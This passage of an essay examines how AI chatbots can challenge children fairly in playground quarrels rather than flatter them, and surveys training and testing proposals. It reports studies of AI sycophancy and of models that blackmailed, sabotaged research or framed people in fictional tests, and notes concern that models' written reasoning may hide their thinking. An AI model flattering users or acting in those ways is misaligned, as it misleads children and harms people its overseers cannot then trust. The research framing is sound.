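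Many accounts are too one-sided to judge. If the girl says only that her friend "always wrecks things", the agent can't know whether he is careless, unlucky or spiteful. It can still say that he deserves another chance if it was an accident, and that she can refuse and tell a teacher if he does it on purpose.

### When the child is right and the adult is wrong

Suppose the boy has hit the girl twice this week when no adult was looking. She refuses to let him into the fort. Her teacher sees only the refusal, calls it unkind and makes her apologise. That evening, she tells a chatbot that the teacher was unfair.

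An agent required to challenge every complaint would ask her to consider the boy's feelings and her teacher's, and she might conclude that she has to play with someone who hits her. An agent required to side with adults could lead her to the same conclusion.

The five steps work better if the agent is willing to agree with the child. It acknowledges that being made to apologise was humiliating and asks what happened before she said no. Once she mentions that the boy hit her, it helps to consider the absent teacher's view, because the teacher didn't see him do it. That explains the teacher's mistake without excusing it. The agent can then say that nobody has to play with a person who hits them and that, if this is what happened, the teacher was wrong.

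But the agent can't tell whether she has made up the hitting to get out of trouble. So the last step matters most. The agent can help her work out how to tell her father or the teacher what happened, including when and where. If her account is true, an adult can then protect her, and if it isn't, someone who knows both children has a chance to find out.

The agent should not talk the child into giving in just to keep the peace. It also should not encourage her to defy the teacher by herself, since she has to go back to class the next day.

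### Whose values should the agent voice?

Even the mild reply to the ten-year-old assumes that one accident is not a good enough reason to exclude a friend, and some families would disagree. Such a judgement can easily become part of a program, as it did in Lilo. Elbaum and colleagues give "Not everyone needs to be invited to everything" as an example of a message that received an ordinary red light. Yet one girl in their study said of the birthday party that "it's your day, you decide what to do," and many parents would say the same.

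Parents have a strong claim to decide what an agent teaches their child. They know her, they are responsible for her, and they will still be in her life after the company has replaced its chatbot. A father who has spent years teaching his daughter that family comes before friends may reasonably object if an agent privately tells her otherwise. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study wanted detailed settings so that one family could forbid what another allowed.

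Children also have rights of their own, which grow with age. Neugnot-Cerioli bases these on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and emphasises freedom of thought, privacy, and respect for children's evolving capacities, meaning their increasing ability to decide for themselves. A 15-year-old needs room to question what her parents believe. If her parents could set an agent to repeat their opinions, it would agree with them as uncritically as a sycophantic agent agrees with her. Experts in the study by Yu and colleagues therefore favoured replies that offer several perspectives and let young people think them through.

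Both claims depend partly on culture. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that Western assumptions about adolescence and autonomy don't automatically apply elsewhere. If an agent urges a girl to tell her grandmother directly, "You were unfair," some families may see that as honest, while others may find it rude. The agent could instead ask how people in her family usually raise a complaint or make up. But the girl may not accept the custom that her parents defend, and an appeal to culture can hide that disagreement.

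Families in the same place also differ. *Maternal Communication with Preschool Children about Morality* describes how mothers in a city in southern Brazil talked about a picture book. The mothers varied in which acts they called wrong and whether they explained why, but they most often condemned one child pushing or hitting another. So an agent can probably be firmer about hitting than about party invitations.

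Yu and colleagues propose "negotiated safety", in which parents can adjust an agent's limits but the child keeps some independence. This seems a fair compromise for manners, religion and how freely to discuss dating, particularly if parents' control loosens as the child gets older. But no setting should let a parent stop an agent from helping a child report abuse, or make it tell her that cruelty is fine. Where decent families differ, the agent can say so, explain the reasons on each side, and suggest that she ask her parents why they hold their view.

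## What training and testing would produce an agent that challenges children well?

A developer could instruct a chatbot to reply in the ways suggested above, but ordinary preference training would still push it towards agreement. That training rewards replies that raters like when they read them, while the aim here is to help a child get on with other people later.

Researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap and tested some of them. The tests used adults and AI models, and were mostly about shopping, factual questions and misconduct by the AI, so they only suggest what might work for children.

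### Changing the raters or their instructions

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue that preference training serves young users poorly because adults supply the ratings. They imagine an anxious teenager who has drawn a sweeping, gloomy conclusion about her friendships. In one reply, the AI sympathises and leaves the conclusion alone. In another, it asks what her evidence is and suggests that she may be misreading people. They argue that adult raters prefer the sympathetic reply because it seems kind and avoids friction. The raters never find out whether, six months later, she has learned to cope or has come to depend on reassurance.

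Raters don't see the long-term results, but Jiao and colleagues offer no data on how adults rate these two kinds of reply, and they trained no model and tested no young people. They also don't show that the raters' age is the problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents liked the friend-like chatbot more than parents did, so replacing adult raters with teenagers might make a chatbot more agreeable. Jiao and colleagues also call this kind of training harmless for adults, which seems to conflict with the experiments on adults' quarrels.

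They propose an emotionally neutral system, which they call a Stoic architecture. It has three parts:

1. A penalty during training lowers the score of any reply whose emotional tone is too close to the user's.
2. Another AI model, instead of human raters, chooses between replies by following written principles. These come from cognitive behavioural therapy and include separating feelings from facts and encouraging users to solve problems themselves.
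3. When a user seems very upset, the chatbot switches to a neutral style, without emotional adjectives or unconditional validation.

The score with the penalty is

helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity of tone − 0.3)

where a similarity of 1 means that the tones match exactly. This penalises the wrong thing. If the girl writes angrily about her fort, "It's maddening when someone wrecks what you've built" may lose points for sounding like her, although it only validates her feeling. A cheerful "Good for you, you don't need him!" may lose none, because its tone is so different from hers.

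The penalty is also small. It can't exceed 0.07, whereas a 55% preference for the approving reply gave that reply an advantage of about 0.2 in the earlier example. If both numbers are on the same scale, the approving reply still scores higher. Jiao and colleagues describe their settings as a theoretical starting point, so a developer could raise them, but a larger penalty would also penalize sympathy more.

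The neutral style would also make the chatbot coldest when a child was most upset. Jiao and colleagues recognise that it might respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and want a separate procedure for crises. But even outside a crisis, a sobbing child probably needs comfort first. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a machine-like tone did not significantly weaken the effect of approval on adults, so neutrality might deprive children of some warmth without protecting them from flattery.

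Keeping human raters but asking them a different question may be better. A developer could show them the friend's account as well as the girl's, then ask which reply would help her most when the two children next meet. Raters who work with children might answer better, but parents and experts disagreed about risk when Yu and colleagues interviewed them. The developer would therefore have to decide whose judgement counts. All of these raters would still be guessing what would happen when the children met.

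### Showing raters what happens next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to spare raters some of this guesswork. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The customer rates the conversation highly, then discovers the truth at home. Because the rating came first, training rewards the false claim.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, puts the consequences before the rating:

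1. A user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. An AI model simulates the outcome, for example that the television lacks the feature the user needed.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the conversation.
4. Training uses these later ratings.

During training, a language model also played the user and the evaluator. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed, or the assistant could earn a good rating by making the simulation too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary errors in the simulation matter less, since the assistant can't exploit them.

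They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two assistants. The utility score in the table is −1 for a product that failed the buyer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Result for shoppers | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
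| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings would have hidden nearly the whole difference.

The training did much less to reduce sycophancy. On a general test where a lower score is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.667, and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700. The models were also small and are now old.

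A quarrel is harder to simulate than a purchase. A simulated purchase can use a list of features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Whether the boy accepts an apology depends on him, and the system has only the girl's description of him. Nearly every apology might succeed in a simulator trained on children's stories. Liang and colleagues say that situations with several stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

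A company could ask the girl the next day how things went and train on her answer. But she might say it went well just because her friend gave in. The company would also gain a reason to keep her coming back. Experts at Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop were uneasy about a chatbot that asked a teenager to return and report on her friend.

### A separate model of social consequences

Compton and Nagendran propose a system with two models. One writes several possible replies. The other, which they call a social consequence model, predicts the effects of each reply, such as whether the user would feel understood or become defensive, and how likely a damaged relationship is to recover. The system then sends the reply with the best predicted effects, given what the user seems to want from the conversation.

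Such predictions have to cover more than the latest message. Compton and Nagendran treat a conversation as a partially observable Markov process, a series of states that nobody can see directly, such as trust, resistance, clarity and emotional closeness. Each reply changes the odds of what comes next.

For example, suppose the girl answers a question about her friend with "whatever". The system might estimate that her resistance has risen and that another question would raise it further. It acknowledges her annoyance instead, and two messages later she is willing to say what he did. Someone rating each reply separately might see little value in the acknowledgement. A model that evaluated the whole conversation could credit the acknowledgement for her later answer, and could also estimate what would have happened if the system had pressed her.

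To learn to challenge children well, the model would need records of conversations that show how each person affected the other, or simulated conversations in which replies have consequences. Records of children's quarrels that include both children's accounts would be hard to collect and very private. Adults' conversations may be a poor substitute, since two five-year-olds can make up by starting to play again without apologising.

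A developer would also have to choose which consequences to reward. If the model predicts only how the girl reacts to the chatbot, the chatbot can earn a high score by making her feel understood, which flattery can do. Predicting how her friend will react to what she does next is closer to the aim but much harder.

Even a good predictor makes mistakes, and a system that picks the highest-scoring reply will tend to pick replies the predictor overrates. A very accurate predictor could also be dangerous, because if the girl wants the other children on her side, a system that serves her apparent goals could help her turn them against the boy. Compton and Nagendran have not built the system, and they describe its predictions as imperfect stand-ins that researchers would have to check in different populations.

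### Training on principles and reasons

A company can also train its models on a document that describes how it wants them to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and states that their behaviour might not always match. A document for a children's agent could include the principle that a child's feeling can be real even when the child's account of what happened is incomplete.

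The difficulty is getting a model to apply such principles in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

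Kutasov and colleagues got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so training on advice about the right subject helped little unless the advice was also well reasoned.

A child's quarrel is also a dilemma for the user rather than the AI, so a developer could try the same approach. Each training reply would explain why the friend's view matters, or why the girl is entitled to refuse someone who hits her. But Kutasov and colleagues measured serious misconduct by an AI working on its own, and did not test whether the training made it less flattering to children or anyone else.

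Fictional stories and documents about the constitution also helped, together reducing the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed AI characters setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, without mentioning blackmail. But models trained on documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thought and when asked what they thought, so a model's ability to recite good principles is weak evidence that it will follow them.

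Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. An agent could likewise learn to be fair about playground quarrels but still flatter a teenager during a role-play.

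Developers may not be able to tell from an agent's written reasoning whether it automatically sides with a child. Lindsey reports growing concern that more of a model's thinking is absent from what it writes. An agent might give a sensible reason for siding with a child when it would have sided with her whatever she had done.

### Reducing sycophancy directly

Training can also target sycophancy directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour. One was sycophancy, meaning here giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training a small model on one computer chip.

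For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an automated system reduced sycophancy and other failures.

These results suggest that reducing agreement with false beliefs can take fairly little effort. They are weaker evidence about social sycophancy, because there is no answer key for whether the girl was unfair to her friend.

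Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. A model could pass these checks and still have become needlessly contrary. If nearly every training example shows a user who is wrong, a model may simply learn to disagree, so the examples should include as many users who are right as users who are wrong.

A model that always disagreed would be as useless a guide as one that always agreed, and both would score 0 on the earlier measure of contingency. A child might learn to ignore the constant objections, or she might give in even when she was right, as the Swedish students usually did with the mistaken robot.

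### A combined objective

A simple objective could reward a reply both for being welcome now and for what follows:

score = L + w × R − p × (F + C)

Here L is how much raters like the reply, from 0 to 1, and R is the chance that the child and the other person later make up on fair terms. F is 1 if the reply approves of unfair conduct, and C is 1 if it criticises fair conduct; each is 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how much R counts, and p sets how much F and C count. L is worth keeping because a child is unlikely to follow advice she hates.

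Suppose the girl's friend knocked down one wall by accident, and ignore the penalties for now. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | "You were right to protect your fort" | "What did he do when you said no?" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked by raters (L) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of making up within a week (R) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score if only liking counts | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score if later repair counts double (w = 2) | 1.4 | 1.6 |

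The ranking reverses if later repair counts with any weight above 1, because the question loses 0.2 on liking and gains 0.2 on repair. If the question raised the chance of making up by only five percentage points, the weight would have to be above 4. The result therefore depends on how much a challenge helps, which nobody has measured in children. A penalty of 0.5 for flattery would lower the approving reply's score to 0.9, but the trainer could apply it only by knowing that the girl had been unfair.

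Preference training would amplify the question's lead of 0.2, as it did the approving reply's lead in the earlier example, so the chatbot could end up asking the question nearly every time. That would be fine for this story, but if the training stories were all like it, the chatbot might respond in much the same way to a girl whose friend had kicked the fort down on purpose.

Repair can also be a bad goal, because a bullied child can end a quarrel quickly by giving in. R should therefore count only outcomes that are fair to both children, and sometimes the best outcome is for them to stay apart. Safety shouldn't be part of the sum, because no amount of liking can make up for a reply that ignores a report of abuse. A developer could disqualify such replies instead.

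### A test for flattery and needless criticism

To find out whether any of this training worked, testers need stories in which the child was right as well as stories in which she was wrong. They could build the test like this:

1. Write pairs of stories that begin with the same words but differ in one important fact. In both, the girl says she sent her friend away because he always wrecks things. In one he knocked down a wall by accident, and in the other he kicked the fort down twice after she had asked him to stop.
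2. Ask parents, teenagers and people who work with children to judge each story separately. Put the stories on which they disagree into a group of their own.
3. Present each story as coming from a child of 5, 10 or 15 and from an adult. Change only the stated age in some versions, and the way the child talks in others.
4. Continue for 20 or 30 messages, with an AI model or an actor playing the child. The important fact comes out only if the agent asks a reasonable question.
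5. Have people grade a sample of the conversations, to check any AI model that grades the rest.

Over a long conversation, the simulated child should sometimes cry, insist or repeat the complaint the next day. An agent that has called the act unfair shouldn't withdraw that judgment just because she is upset, but it should revise it if she adds that the boy hit her. The test needs both emotional pressure and new facts, because otherwise testers might mistake stubbornness for honesty.

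In the stories where the child was unfair, the agent succeeds if it makes this clear without excusing the act or attacking her character. In the stories where she was fair, it succeeds if it supports her without adding criticism the judges thought undeserved. Chen and colleagues combined their test scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if a model makes no progress on one of the tests. For two success rates, it is the square root of their product. This table uses invented agents to show why that is useful here.

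| Agent | Success when the child was unfair | Success when the child was fair | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always disagrees | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Never takes a position | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually judges well | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

An ordinary average of the two success rates would give half marks to an agent that ignored the story. Testers should still publish both rates, because a parent may want to know whether an agent errs towards flattery or criticism. Where the judges disagree, as they might about birthday invitations, the agent should explain the different views instead of giving a verdict.

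Testers should keep some stories secret and set some in situations that the training never covered, such as a group chat or a quarrel between brothers. Otherwise a developer could train an agent to pass the test without changing much else about its behavior.

Existing tests include some of what is needed. KORA has AI models play children of different ages and counts flattery as a risk. *CAREBench* includes replies that make a minor more dependent on an AI. Klem and Peters showed a model both sides of the same conflict to see whether it found whoever was speaking blameless. Their method is close to the matched stories, although they took their conflicts from Reddit. A developer could combine these methods and add the cases in which the child deserves support.

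Jiao and colleagues propose something similar for emotional support. Psychologists who specialise in adolescence would rate how well replies separate feelings from facts and encourage independent problem-solving. The raters would have to agree well beyond chance, with a kappa above 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers would start with 500 pairs of written replies, move on to simulated users, and only then involve adolescents. They would also interview users to find out when a challenge starts to feel dismissive. This is worth asking children of any age, because those who feel dismissed may stop listening even when the criticism is fair.

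### What a trial with children would need

Only a trial with children, not a good test score, could show that the agent helps them treat their friends better. Researchers would need permission from parents and agreement from the children, after explaining the trial in words a ten-year-old understands. A child should be able to stop at any time without giving a reason. An independent ethics committee should review the plan.

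The choice of comparison group matters most. Researchers could recruit children who already confide in a chatbot, then assign some to a version that challenges them and the rest to one with ordinary safeguards. They should not give children a chatbot made more flattering than the ones children already use just to measure the harm. Before this trial, they could test the agent with adults, then teenagers, then younger children discussing invented quarrels with an adult nearby, much as researchers did with Lilo.

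Some children will mention bullying, abuse or self-harm, so someone must be able to read the conversations and a trained adult must be available to respond. The researchers should tell the children from the start that their conversations can be read, and what would be passed on to a parent or a child-protection service. They should also decide in advance what would make them end the trial early, such as signs that children were becoming more isolated or giving in to bullies.

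A trial that is too small could expose children to these risks without answering the question. Researchers would need about 250 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is roughly the effect on adults' willingness to make up in the live chat.

The researchers would also need to hear from the other children. The girl might say that she and her friend had made up even though he was still avoiding her. But he never signed up for the study, and she may have told the chatbot things about him that he would hate a stranger to read. He and his parents also have to agree before the researchers question him.
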